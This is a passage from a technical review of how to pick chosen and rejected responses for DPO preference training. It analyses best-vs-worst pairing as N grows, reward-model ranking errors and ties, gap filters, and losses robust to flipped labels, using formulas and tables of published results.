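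The experimental evidence fits this but is thin. Kim and colleagues' pairs were off-policy, as were the two harmful Qwen datasets of Geng and colleagues. Geng and colleagues' results suggest that displacement is most harmful when both responses are much better than the model being trained, because training then makes good behaviour less likely. On-policy pairs avoid that case, because the worst of N samples is normally below the policy's average. Cai and colleagues tracked the probabilities of responses from smaller models and from models of the student's own size during training, and found that these did not explain which source produced the better student. On-policy worst-of-N responses are probably less exposed to displacement, but less displacement doesn't guarantee a better model.

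### Rare failures

The worst response has its clearest use when a model occasionally fails badly, for example by inventing a dangerous instruction or repeating itself without end. Suppose 1% of responses to every prompt fail like this, and the reward model always ranks them last. With N = 16, the chance that a batch contains at least one failure is

$$1-0.99^{16}\approx 14.9\%$$

Under best-vs-worst, the rejected response is then a failure for about 15% of prompts. Under best-vs-random, the rejected response is picked at random from 15, and a batch contains 0.16 failures on average, so the chance of picking a failure is $0.16/15$, or about 1.1%. In a dataset of 10,000 prompts, roughly 1,490 rejected responses would be failures under best-vs-worst and 110 under best-vs-random.

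All-pairs falls between the two in the share of comparisons that reject a failure in favour of a better response, at about 2%. But with 120 pairs per prompt, the 10,000 prompts would yield nearly 24,000 such comparisons, many of them repeating the same failure against different partners. Fine-tuning on the best responses would include almost no failures, so it would reduce them only indirectly, by making other responses more likely.

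The fourteenfold difference between best-vs-worst and best-vs-random depends on failures being spread thinly over prompts. Suppose instead that 2% of prompts cause a failure half the time and the rest never do. The overall failure rate is still 1%, but best-vs-worst now rejects a failure for 2% of prompts and best-vs-random for 1.1%, so the advantage is less than twofold. If 1% of prompts always cause a failure, all N responses to those prompts fail, so the chosen response is a failure under any pairing rule. A developer then needs chosen responses for those prompts from another source, which is the situation the coverage argument describes.

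## What happens as N grows

When a developer samples more responses per prompt, the best one gets better and the worst one gets worse. If the reward-model scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of N responses lies on average $e_N$ standard deviations (SD) above the mean score, where

$$e_N=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}z\,N\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the distribution below $z$. The worst of N lies as far below the mean as the best lies above it. This distance is 1.16 SD for N = 5 and 2.97 SD for N = 400, so drawing eighty times as many samples raises the best response by only 1.8 SD.

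Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested whether best-vs-worst pairing benefits from larger N. They used two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, off the shelf, and two base models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, which they first fine-tuned on conversations. Each model wrote between 5 and 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt at temperature 0.8, or up to 400 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The reward model ArmoRM scored the responses. They then ran DPO on the best-vs-worst pairs and evaluated the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2.

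The table gives their LC win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct next to the positions expected for normally distributed scores.

| N | Expected position of the best | Expected reward gap | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1.16 SD | 2.3 SD | 45.2% |
| 20 | +1.87 SD | 3.7 SD | 46.9% |
| 60 | +2.32 SD | 4.6 SD | 43.0% |
| 200 | +2.75 SD | 5.5 SD | 43.1% |
| 400 | +2.97 SD | 5.9 SD | 42.0% |

The win rate rose slightly at N = 20 and then fell below its starting value. The fine-tuned Llama base model fluctuated without a consistent gain, the fine-tuned Mistral base model declined, and Mistral-7B-Instruct improved slightly before declining.

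The fall from 45.2% to 42.0% is not large for this benchmark. With 805 questions, a win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 points. Meng and colleagues had also reported 48.2% for DPO on the same model with five samples, three points above Xiao and colleagues' result. It is safer to conclude that best-vs-worst stopped improving than that it became harmful. Even a plateau is surprising, because the chosen responses kept getting better.

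### Seven positions and 21 pairings

To find out which half of the pair was responsible, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean and standard deviation (SD) of their scores. They picked the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, plus those closest to the mean and to one and two SD on either side of it. They preferred these positions to equal-sized rank groups because reward scores are often skewed or clustered, so the score gap between neighbouring ranks can be small in one part of the range and large in another.

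Seven positions make 21 pairings, and the higher-scored response in each pair is always the chosen one. Training each of the four models on each pairing gave 84 policies. The table shows the LC win rates for the pairings whose chosen response was the highest-scored of all.

| Rejected response | Llama base | Llama Instruct | Mistral base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |
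| −2 SD | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| −1 SD | 18.6% | 47.8% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| Mean | 17.8% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| +1 SD | 17.6% | 38.1% | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| +2 SD | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |

The response at −2 SD worked best as the rejected response for all four models. It also did better than the lowest-scoring one in all 16 comparisons where the chosen response was at or above the mean. This consistency is much stronger evidence than any single difference, although the runs share prompts and samples.

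This changes the data only slightly. Among 200 normally distributed scores, about 4.5 on average are more than two standard deviations below the mean, so the rejected response is usually around the fifth lowest. Skipping the few responses below it raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by five points. Moving the rejected response from that position up to the mean, past nearly half of the samples, lowered the win rate by only 0.4 points.

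Using an average response as the rejected response, instead of the lowest-scoring one, improved results by 4.6 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and worsened them by the same amount for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Rejected responses near the top of the range gave poor results for every model.

Xiao and colleagues recommend a chosen response at +2 SD or the maximum, and say that pairing +2 SD with −2 SD did best in most cases. That pairing scored highest of all 21 for the two Llama models, but by less than half a point. For the two Mistral models, pairing the maximum with −2 SD scored about 1.5 points higher. These results give little reason to avoid the maximum when the rejected response is at −2 SD.

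The pattern was the same with 400 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Pairing the highest-scored response with the one two standard deviations below the mean score gave 49.1%, compared with 42.0% when it was paired with the lowest-scored response and 28.4% when it was paired with the one two standard deviations above the mean.

They also tried positions at three and four SD from the mean, found no real difference from using the highest or lowest response, and concluded that going beyond two SD brings no further benefit. However, with 200 normally distributed scores per prompt, about 76% of prompts have no score below −3 SD. The response closest to −3 SD is then the lowest one, so the datasets they compared were mostly the same.

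### Best of N against the worst of five

Xiao and colleagues used these results to derive a simpler recipe. They sample N responses and use the highest-scored as the chosen response and the lowest-scored of five picked at random from the N as the rejected one. At N = 5, this is the same as pairing the best response with the worst. As N grows, the chosen response improves while the average quality of the rejected one stays the same.

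With this recipe, all four models improved as N rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. Performance also rose and then levelled off when a different reward model, Skywork, scored the responses. The models showed no losses on four academic benchmarks covering science questions, common sense, truthfulness and school maths.

Xiao and colleagues compare their results with published scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With 400 samples, their method scored 49.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and 37.3 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, while best-vs-worst scored 42.0% and 34.5. But the published DPO model of Meng and colleagues had reached 48.2% and 35.2 with only five samples, and their SimPO model had reached 53.7% on AlpacaEval 2. The gain from extra samples is clear within Xiao and colleagues' own runs but small compared with other people's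 results, which matters when each prompt needs hundreds of responses.

If scores are normally distributed, the worst of five responses averages 1.16 SD below the mean and falls more than 2 SD below it for only 11% of prompts. It is therefore an inaccurate stand-in for the response at −2 SD, although it has been described as an effective one. A developer would need about 27 samples for the lowest response to average −2 SD.

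The recipe can still work because, for some models, a rejected response at −1 SD is nearly as good as one at −2 SD. With the highest-scored response as chosen, moving the rejected response from −2 SD to −1 SD lowered the Llama models' results by 0.5 and 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from noise. It lowered the Mistral models' results by 2.3 and 2.5 points. The recipe may therefore lose some of the benefit of a −2 SD response for Mistral, and taking the worst of 20 or 30 might have been better. For Llama, any rejected response from −2 SD to the mean would probably have been good enough.

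### Does a wide reward gap saturate the loss?

Xiao and colleagues use the training loss to explain why best-vs-worst fails. They recorded the loss on six datasets, all of which used the highest-scored response as the chosen one. The loss fell further when the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses was wider. It fell furthest for best-vs-worst, which they take as a possible sign of overfitting, and hardly moved when the rejected response was at +2 SD, which they take as underfitting.

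The reward gap can't directly saturate the DPO loss, because the loss is computed from implicit rewards, not reward-model scores. The loss can fall faster on wide-gap pairs only if their responses are easier for the policy to distinguish.

Easy pairs could still do harm, as a small example shows. Suppose the implicit-reward difference depends on two features, answer quality and whether the text has broken down. In every pair, the chosen response is one unit better in quality. If the rejected response has broken down, it is also three units worse on the second feature.

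Gradient descent from zero raises the two coefficients in the ratio 1 to 3. When the quality coefficient reaches $t$, the implicit-reward difference is

$$1\times t+3\times 3t=10t$$

Without the breakdown, the difference would be just $t$. A pair's gradient weight drops from 0.5 to 0.1 when the difference reaches 2.2. At that point, the quality coefficient is 2.2 if the texts differ only in quality, but 0.22 if the rejected texts have broken down. In the second case, the policy has mainly learned to avoid broken text, and further training on these pairs will change little else.

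The loss curves give a way to test this. For a pair with loss $L$, the gradient weight is $1-e^{-L}$. The lowest curve ended at roughly 0.3 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.1 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which correspond to average weights of at most 0.26 and 0.10. Updates at the end of training were therefore at most about half their initial strength for Llama and a fifth for Mistral. If saturation were the main cause of the harm, the lowest-scored responses should have reduced Mistral's performance more than Llama's. But replacing them with responses at −2 SD raised Mistral's win rate by only 0.7 points, compared with 5.0 for Llama. The comparison is rough because the two runs may have used different training settings, but it counts against saturation as the main cause.

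The grid of 21 pairings also separates the width of the gap from the identity of the rejected response. For normal scores and N = 200, the highest response against −2 SD has an expected gap of 4.75 SD, and so does +2 SD against the lowest response. The results were very different:

| Pairing (gap of 4.75 SD) | Llama base | Llama Instruct | Mistral base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest / −2 SD | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
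| +2 SD / lowest | 14.8% | 42.6% | 15.3% | 30.9% |

Real scores may have a longer tail at the bottom, which would make the second gap wider than 4.75 SD. But best-vs-worst, which has the widest gap of the pairings that rejected the lowest response, had the highest win rate of those pairings for every model. The wide gap therefore did no visible harm in itself, and something about the lowest-scored responses was harmful.

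The loss of middling comparisons at large N, which Pukdee and colleagues describe, doesn't explain it either. Each of the 21 datasets compares just two positions, so a dataset that rejects the response at −2 SD also leaves out most of the range.

### What the lowest-scored responses contain

The lowest-scoring of five responses is usually mediocre, but the lowest-scoring of 200 may be a complete failure, such as a garbled, cut-off or off-topic answer. The evidence that this happened in these experiments is indirect.

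Suppose again that 1% of responses fail in this way and always get the lowest scores. The rejected response is then a failure in $1-0.99^N$ of best-vs-worst pairs, which is 5% at N = 5, 18% at N = 20, 45% at N = 60, 87% at N = 200 and 98% at N = 400. As N grows, the dataset goes from mostly comparing good answers with mediocre ones to mostly comparing good answers with a rare failure.

The alternatives that worked better avoid this. The fifth-lowest of 200 responses is a failure only if at least five of the 200 are failures, which happens for 5.2% of prompts. The worst of five is a failure for 4.9%. These rates are almost equal, although the fifth-lowest of 200 lies much further below the mean, which would explain why the worst of five can replace the response at −2 SD. But the similarity depends on how often responses fail overall. If 3% of responses failed, the fifth-lowest of 200 would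 usually be a failure, while the worst of five would be one for only 14% of prompts.

A failure rate of 1% is plausible for small models on some tasks, given how often Cardoso and colleagues' transcription models looped. Training against such failures is worthwhile if removing them is the developer's goal. But AlpacaEval 2 compares answers to ordinary questions, and a model that fails on 1% of them can gain at most one point by eliminating those failures. Pairs that target failures therefore do little to raise the benchmark score.

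In Cai and colleagues' programming experiments, student models learned little from meaningless text used as rejected responses, and more from wrong programs taken from other problems. The advantage was 1.28 points for the 7-billion-parameter student, and 0.73 points for the 14-billion-parameter one when the researchers also shuffled the programs' words. A cut-off or off-topic answer would therefore probably still be somewhat useful as a rejected response, and a garbled one much less so.

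The same experiments show that a rejected response can be too close to what the policy writes as well as too far from it. Sources whose wrong programs were more likely under the reference model produced worse students, with a correlation of −0.97 for the smallest student. So rejected responses became more useful as they became less likely, but only while they still looked like attempts at the task. Xiao and colleagues' results show a similar turning point for reward-model score rather than likelihood.

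Another possible explanation is that the lowest score out of hundreds is a mistake by the reward model, in which case the pair teaches the policy to avoid an acceptable answer. Reading a few hundred of the lowest-scored responses would show which explanation is closer to the truth, and would cost very little compared with the sampling.

### How bad the rejected response should be

Xiao and colleagues call the choice of rejected response crucial, while Pan and colleagues found that it matters little. They disagree mostly because they use "worst" differently. Pan and colleagues' data had one response in each of five quality tiers, and the worst was the response in the lowest tier. The lowest of five normally distributed scores is on average 1.16 SD below the mean, well inside the range where Xiao and colleagues' results are also fairly flat. Pan and colleagues' five responses also came from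 several existing sources, so the worst was probably a complete answer from a weaker model rather than a rare failure by a good one.

Varying the rejected response between −2 SD and the mean changed the win rate by 0.4 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 1.3 for the Llama base model and 2.3 for the Mistral base model. Pan and colleagues found a range of 2.9 points on UltraFeedback. Only Mistral-7B-Instruct had a larger range, at 5.3 points.

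The two studies also agree about the chosen response. Pan and colleagues found that better responses on both sides helped even at a nearly constant gap, and the grid allows the same comparison with a gap of two SD:

| Chosen / rejected | Llama base | Llama Instruct | Mistral base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean / −2 SD | 14.3% | 38.8% | 12.5% | 24.8% |
| +1 SD / −1 SD | 17.5% | 43.7% | 13.7% | 29.6% |
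| +2 SD / mean | 18.6% | 47.8% | 16.7% | 26.8% |

Moving both responses up by two standard deviations raised the win rate by 9.0 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, about 4 points for each base model and 1.9 points for Mistral-7B-Instruct, where the middle pairing did best. So the quality of the chosen response matters even when the gap between the two responses stays the same. Pan and colleagues' conclusion about rejected responses holds for N around five but doesn't extend to the lowest of hundreds, which they did not test.

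Theory gives no reason to look for the worst possible response either. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) describes a divide among researchers, some of whom want the widest possible gap while others want pairs with minimal differences. Instead of starting from the gap, the paper starts from the policy the developer wants, $\pi^*$, and derives the rejected distribution that would make DPO reach it. If the chosen responses are ordinary samples from the reference model, the answer is

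$$\pi_l(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Pan and colleagues' formula for independent pairs gives the same result when solved for the rejected distribution. If the goal is a best-of-5 policy and $\beta=0.1$, the density of the ideal rejected responses relative to the reference model is proportional to $u^{-0.4}$, where $u$ is the quantile. Their average quantile is 0.375, so they are only slightly worse than ordinary samples, which average 0.5. The worst of 200 has an average quantile of 0.005.

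For a best-of-11 policy or better at the same $\beta$, the area under the curve is infinite, so no rejected distribution is enough to produce the policy by itself. The chosen responses also have to be better than ordinary ones. The formula assumes unlimited independent pairs, so it can't be used to set the position of a rejected response in practice, but it shows that the policy can improve a lot without extremely bad rejected responses.

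### How far the result extends

The 84 policies all come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that were already old by 2026, and Xiao and colleagues trained only one policy for each combination of model and pairing. The main benchmark scores answers by a judge model's preferences, and they checked other benchmarks only for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also kept the training settings fixed across datasets. A lower learning rate, a different $\beta$ or earlier stopping might work better for best-vs-worst pairs from 200 samples, because the loss on those pairs falls fastest.

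Other experiments are consistent with this result where they overlap, but few go beyond N = 16. Khaki and colleagues used 16 samples and found best-vs-worst about as good as best-vs-random. The worst of 16 lies at −1.77 SD on average, which is above the region where Xiao and colleagues saw the damage. Cai and colleagues used larger models and answers that tests can check, but they varied the source of the rejected responses rather than the number of samples. If such tests only mark answers as pass or fail, all the failures share the lowest score, so a larger N no longer singles out the strangest of them unless a second score breaks the tie.

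Developers have mostly used small N. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) uses best-vs-worst pairs and cites earlier work as showing that five samples per prompt are enough for significant gains. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes pairs drawn from four samples, where the worst lies 1.03 standard deviations below the mean on average.

*BEACON* (2025) describes a method that chooses the number of samples separately for each prompt. It starts with three, decides after each further sample whether another is worth drawing, and stops by 16. It then pairs the highest-scored response with the lowest. For normal scores and a fixed number of samples, the rejected response would lie at −0.85 SD with three samples and −1.77 SD with 16, so its quality varies between prompts along with that of the chosen response. A developer could avoid this variation in the rejected response by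 combining the method with Xiao and colleagues' recipe and always taking the rejected response from the first three samples.

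## Errors in ranking the responses

A reward model sometimes gives the worse of two responses the higher score. If those responses form a pair, DPO trains the policy to favour the worse one. Responses far apart in score are less likely to be in the wrong order, which is one of the main arguments for best-vs-worst pairing. How much this pairing helps depends on how closely scores follow quality. To estimate the benefit, we assume for now that the errors are random and favour no particular kind of response.

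### How often a pair is in the wrong order

Suppose that score $s$ and true quality $q$ are jointly normal across a model's responses to a prompt, with correlation $\rho$, and measure both in standard deviations (SD) from their means. Then

$$q=\rho s+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a standard normal error independent of the score. The pairing rules use only the scores, so they don't affect the errors. If two responses differ by $d$ in score, their difference in quality has mean $\rho d$ and variance $2(1-\rho^2)$. The higher-scored response is therefore the better one with probability

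$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho\,d}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho^2)}}\right)$$

For two random responses, the difference in score and the difference in quality also have correlation $\rho$. They have the same sign with probability $\tfrac12+\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which is 67% at $\rho=0.5$.

The table uses $\rho=0.5$. For best-vs-worst pairs, the average gap is $2e_N$, where $e_N$ is the average highest score among N responses, in standard deviations (SD) above the mean. At N = 5 the gap is 2.33 SD, so the formula gives $\Phi(0.5\times 2.33/1.225)=\Phi(0.95)$, or 83%. For best-vs-random pairs, the N scores average zero, so the N − 1 scores left after removing the best average $-e_N/(N-1)$, and the average gap is $e_N\,N/(N-1)$.

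| Rule | Average score gap | Correct at the average gap | Correct over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair, or all-pairs at any N | 1.13 SD | 67.7% | 67% |
| Best-vs-random, N = 5 | 1.45 SD | 72.4% | 71% |
| Best-vs-random, N = 16 | 1.88 SD | 77.9% | 76% |
| Best-vs-worst, N = 5 | 2.33 SD | 82.9% | 81% |
| Best-vs-worst, N = 16 | 3.53 SD | 92.5% | 92% |

Accuracy at the average gap is slightly higher than the average accuracy across pairs, because pairs with small gaps lose more accuracy than pairs with large gaps gain. The last column corrects for this. By symmetry, random-vs-worst has the same accuracy as best-vs-random.

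The relevant $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and quality among responses to the same prompt, which can be much lower than the overall correlation. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across the whole dataset but only 0.27 within prompts, because much of the overall agreement was about which prompts got good answers. In the normal model at N = 5, a correlation of 0.47 would make 81% of best-vs-worst pairs correct at the average gap, while 0.27 would make only 68% correct.

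### West-of-N

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on best-vs-worst pairs, arguing that these pairs are more likely to be labelled correctly. They first trained a base preference model on existing comparisons and used it to pick the best and worst of N responses to each new prompt. They then trained a new reward model on both the existing comparisons and the new pairs.

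Their theorem assumes that the base model's predicted probability of one response beating another is within $\epsilon$ of the true probability for every pair. With unlimited samples, the selected pair is the one with the highest predicted probability. If some pair has a certain winner, its predicted probability is at least $1-\epsilon$, and the selected pair's must be at least as high. The true probability that the selected pair is in the right order is therefore at least $1-2\epsilon$. This guarantees 80% for $\epsilon=0.1$, but only 50%, the same as chance, for $\epsilon=0.25$. The theorem gives no guarantee for a particular N, and it applies only if the error bound also holds for the unusual responses that appear when N is large.

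Pace and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and UltraFeedback. They trained the base model on half of each dataset's comparisons and sampled 64 responses to each prompt in the other half. Accuracy on held-out human comparisons rose by up to about 2.3%, compared with about 1% from doubling the human data in earlier work. They also compared pairing rules on the Reddit summaries:

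| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy | Accuracy on clear cases | Win rate of its pick from 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the human comparisons | 70.9% | 78.0% | 85.2% |
| The same plus pairs of two samples | 70.2% | 76.6% | 85.0% |
| The same plus best-vs-random pairs | 69.5% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| The same plus best-vs-worst pairs | 72.5% | 79.7% | 90.4% |

The last column shows how often a separate judge preferred the reward model's pick from 64 responses to a single ordinary response. Only best-vs-worst pairs improved accuracy. Best-vs-random pairs lowered it but may have slightly improved the picks, so accuracy on old human comparisons doesn't fully measure how useful a reward model is on new responses.

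Pace and colleagues also tried two filters. One kept pairs whose order the base model predicted with high confidence, and the other kept pairs whose responses were likely under the model that wrote them. Both brought further gains. Earlier researchers had found that filtering human comparisons by confidence made reward models worse. Pace and colleagues suggest the results differed because filtering shrank the limited set of human comparisons, and because human labels on close cases are more informative than a base model's guesses.

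Later work shows that cleaner labels explain only part of the advantage of best-vs-worst pairs. Pukdee and colleagues used error-free labels and still found an advantage when pairs were scarce, so the wider margins must help by themselves. Pace and colleagues saw no decline up to N = 64, but they measured reward models. For policies trained with DPO, Xiao and colleagues found no lasting gain from best-vs-worst at large N.

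### Coarse scores and ties

The normal model assumes that scores are continuous, but many judges give whole numbers. Suppose a judge scoring from 1 to 10 gives 20% of a model's responses a 9, 40% an 8, 25% a 7 and 15% a 6. At N = 5, at least two responses share the top score for 54% of prompts, and at least two share the bottom score for 44%. At N = 16, these figures rise to 89% and 79%. The choice among tied responses is arbitrary, and a larger N mostly adds responses to the top group instead of identifying a better one.

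When responses tie for the top score, a best-vs-worst pair is still in the right order by the judge's scores, but the chosen response is less carefully selected. A tie between the chosen and rejected responses is worse because the label is then random. In the example with N = 5, this happens in 21% of best-vs-random pairs unless the developer excludes them. Under best-vs-worst, it happens only when all five scores are equal, which is about 1% of prompts.

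A finer scale doesn't always help. Landesberg let GPT-5 give any score from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values. Two responses to the same prompt tied in 66.5% of comparisons, and the top score was almost never unique. Choosing the highest-scored of four responses, with ties broken at random, found the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Asking the judge to compare two responses directly worked better. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and agreement with the reference scores rose from 60.5% to 80.6%, counting each tie as half right. Some of these pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which made the task easier. The improvement was also less consistent when Landesberg chose among four responses with a limited number of comparisons.

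Ties also reduce the amount of training data. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) sampled four responses to each of 5,000 prompts and formed best-vs-worst pairs. Judge scores yielded between 2,957 and 3,696 pairs per round, depending on the model, compared with 4,000 in the runs that used a reward model's scores. Averaging several scores is an easy way to reduce ties. The four-criterion average that Zhou and colleagues used can take 17 different values instead of five.

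### Minimum-gap filters

Many developers discard pairs with a small reward gap, as the LLM-jp-4 team did. In the normal model with $\rho=0.5$, a pair needs a gap of at least 3.1 SD to be 90% likely to be in the right order. The best and worst responses are that far apart for about one prompt in six at N = 5 and about two thirds of prompts at N = 16, so a filter this strict discards most prompts when N is small.

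The filter removes prompts whose responses all have similar scores. For some of these prompts, the responses are equally good or equally bad. For others, the judge misses a real difference. Dropping a prompt whose responses are equal in quality loses nothing, since its preference label would be random. But the filter also drops prompts where the best response is only slightly better than the rest.

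A fixed threshold also becomes less effective as N grows. If all responses to a prompt are equally good, their scores differ only because of scoring errors. The gap between the highest and lowest scores exceeds three standard deviations of the scoring error for 21% of such prompts at N = 5 and 75% at N = 16. A developer who increases N should therefore raise the threshold.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, keep the small-gap pairs and give them less influence. They replace the DPO loss for a pair with

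$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\Delta\big),$$

where the offset $\Delta$ grows with the reward gap. At the first update, a pair's gradient weight is $\sigma(\Delta)$ instead of one half, which is 0.62 for an offset of 0.5 and 0.88 for an offset of 2. In tests with GPT-2 Large, an old and small model, this usually gave a higher reward at a given divergence from the reference model. Those tests used scores that the researchers treated as correct. With an unreliable judge, the offset also gives more weight to a pair in the wrong order if its score gap is large.

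### Training DPO on wrong labels

Researchers measure the harm from wrong labels by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share $\epsilon$ of pairs. The average first update keeps its direction, but its size is multiplied by $1-2\epsilon$, which reduces it to 60% at $\epsilon=0.2$. Later updates can also fit the wrong labels.

Two older remedies assume that $\epsilon$ is known and the same for every pair. Write $d$ for the implicit-reward difference between the chosen and the rejected response and $L=-\log\sigma(d)$ for the DPO loss. Swapping the labels changes the loss to $L+d$. Conservative DPO (cDPO) averages the two losses with weights $1-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Robust DPO (rDPO) instead subtracts the expected effect of the flips, using a formula given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026):

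$$L_{\text{cDPO}}=L+\epsilon d,\qquad L_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\epsilon)L-\epsilon(L+d)}{1-2\epsilon}=L-\frac{\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\,d$$

The rDPO loss, averaged over random label flips, equals the ordinary loss on correct labels. cDPO changes the loss in the opposite direction. At $\epsilon=0.2$, cDPO stops widening the difference at $d=\log 4\approx 1.39$, while rDPO always pushes it wider.

Newer methods estimate each pair's reliability from the policy itself. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compares a pair's implicit-reward difference with the running average, then mixes three losses, which keep the label, reverse it, or treat the pair as a tie. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (RW-DPO; Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 is ordinary DPO, 0.5 ignores the pair, and 0 reverses the preference. A penalty keeps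 the weight at 1 unless the policy clearly contradicts the label.

Luo and colleagues compared these losses by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. The table gives each model's win rate against a model trained with DPO on the original labels, averaged over three runs and using a reward model to judge the answers.

| Loss | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
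|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Ordinary DPO lost about 4 points with 10% of labels flipped and 15 points with 30%. Using the exact flip rate helped rDPO recover part of the loss, but cDPO did worse than ordinary DPO. The two newer methods showed no decline and outperformed DPO trained on the original labels.

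It is unclear how much of the benefit of PLC-DPO and RW-DPO comes from finding the wrong labels. Luo and colleagues calculated that PLC-DPO corrected deliberately flipped pairs no more often than chance, although its win rates matched those of RW-DPO. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped pairs but also 11–13% of the correct ones. Cho and colleagues report better detection for PLC-DPO, with an AUROC of 73% when they flipped 20% of labels. Both methods also helped when no labels were deliberately flipped, so part of their benefit may come from correcting errors already in UltraFeedback or from limiting how strongly the policy fits each pair.

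A single label gives little evidence of whether it is wrong. Luo and colleagues prove that even if the true reward difference $d$ is known and half of all labels are flipped, the best possible test of whether a pair's label was flipped is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. This is 27% for a difference of 1 and 5% for a difference of 3, so errors are hardest to detect on close pairs.

The flat win rates may not hold on other data. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports an experiment on safety comparisons in which every method tested, including cDPO and rDPO, got worse as the share of flipped labels rose to 30%.

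Ties can also harm DPO. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of equally scored responses, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. A judge that scores coarsely can produce such pairs, especially when the best response is paired with a random one.

Random flips probably exaggerate the harm from scoring errors, because they reverse clear-cut pairs as often as close ones, while scoring errors tend to reverse close pairs, which does less harm. In the normal model at $\rho=0.5$ and N = 5, when a best-vs-worst pair with the average score gap is in the right order, the chosen response's true quality is higher by 1.54 SD on average. When the pair is in the wrong order, the rejected response is better by only 0.65 SD on average.

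### Accuracy and information

Labels on best-vs-worst pairs are more accurate because the responses are easier to compare, but the policy may learn less from easy comparisons. In Landesberg's direct comparisons, GPT-5 was right 94.1% of the time when the responses differed widely in quality and 66.3% of the time when they were close. A developer who keeps only pairs with a wide quality gap gets more accurate labels but loses most comparisons between good and better answers.

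A label on a wide-gap pair can be more accurate than one on a close pair but provide less information, if the policy already orders most wide-gap pairs correctly. For a rough calculation, suppose labels are 92% accurate on wide-gap pairs and 70% accurate on close pairs. One bit is the information in a correct answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the policy has no information about the order of any pair at the start of training, a wide-gap label provides 0.60 bits and a close-pair label provides 0.12. Later, the policy may order 98% of wide-gap pairs correctly but still be guessing on the close ones. A wide-gap label then provides only 0.06 bits, half as much as a close-pair label.

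By this measure, best-vs-worst pairing is better early in training or when pairs are scarce, and close comparisons become more valuable later. This pattern fits Pukdee and colleagues' synthetic experiment better than their results on real text. The calculation treats each pair separately, but a language model can apply what it learns from one pair to others.

Developers can also improve labels on close pairs by judging each pair several times. If a judge is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five votes is right 84% of the time, about the same as best-vs-worst at N = 5 in the normal model. This fails if the judge repeats its mistakes. For example, a judge that prefers longer answers will probably favour the longer one in all five votes.

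## Over-optimisation of the reward model

Training can raise the reward-model score while true quality stalls or falls. This over-optimisation can happen even when every pair is labelled correctly, because the chosen response can be better than the rejected one and still differ from it mainly in features that the reward model overvalues. The effects of random scoring errors largely cancel over thousands of pairs. But an error that favours a recognisable feature, such as length or a confident tone, recurs across prompts, and DPO can learn that feature as readily as it learns quality.

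### Quality and error in the reward gap

The normal model of scoring errors also works in the other direction, splitting a response's score $s$ into true quality $q$ and the reward model's error $e$:

$$s=\rho\,q+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;e$$

Quality and error are independent here, and each has a standard deviation (SD) of 1. Responses with score $s$ have an average quality of $\rho s$ and an average error of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,s$. Two responses whose scores differ by $d$ therefore differ on average by $\rho d$ in quality and by $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,d$ in error. The table gives these differences at $\rho=0.5$.

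| Rule | Score gap | Quality gap | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-pairs, any N | 1.13 SD | 0.56 SD | 0.98 SD |
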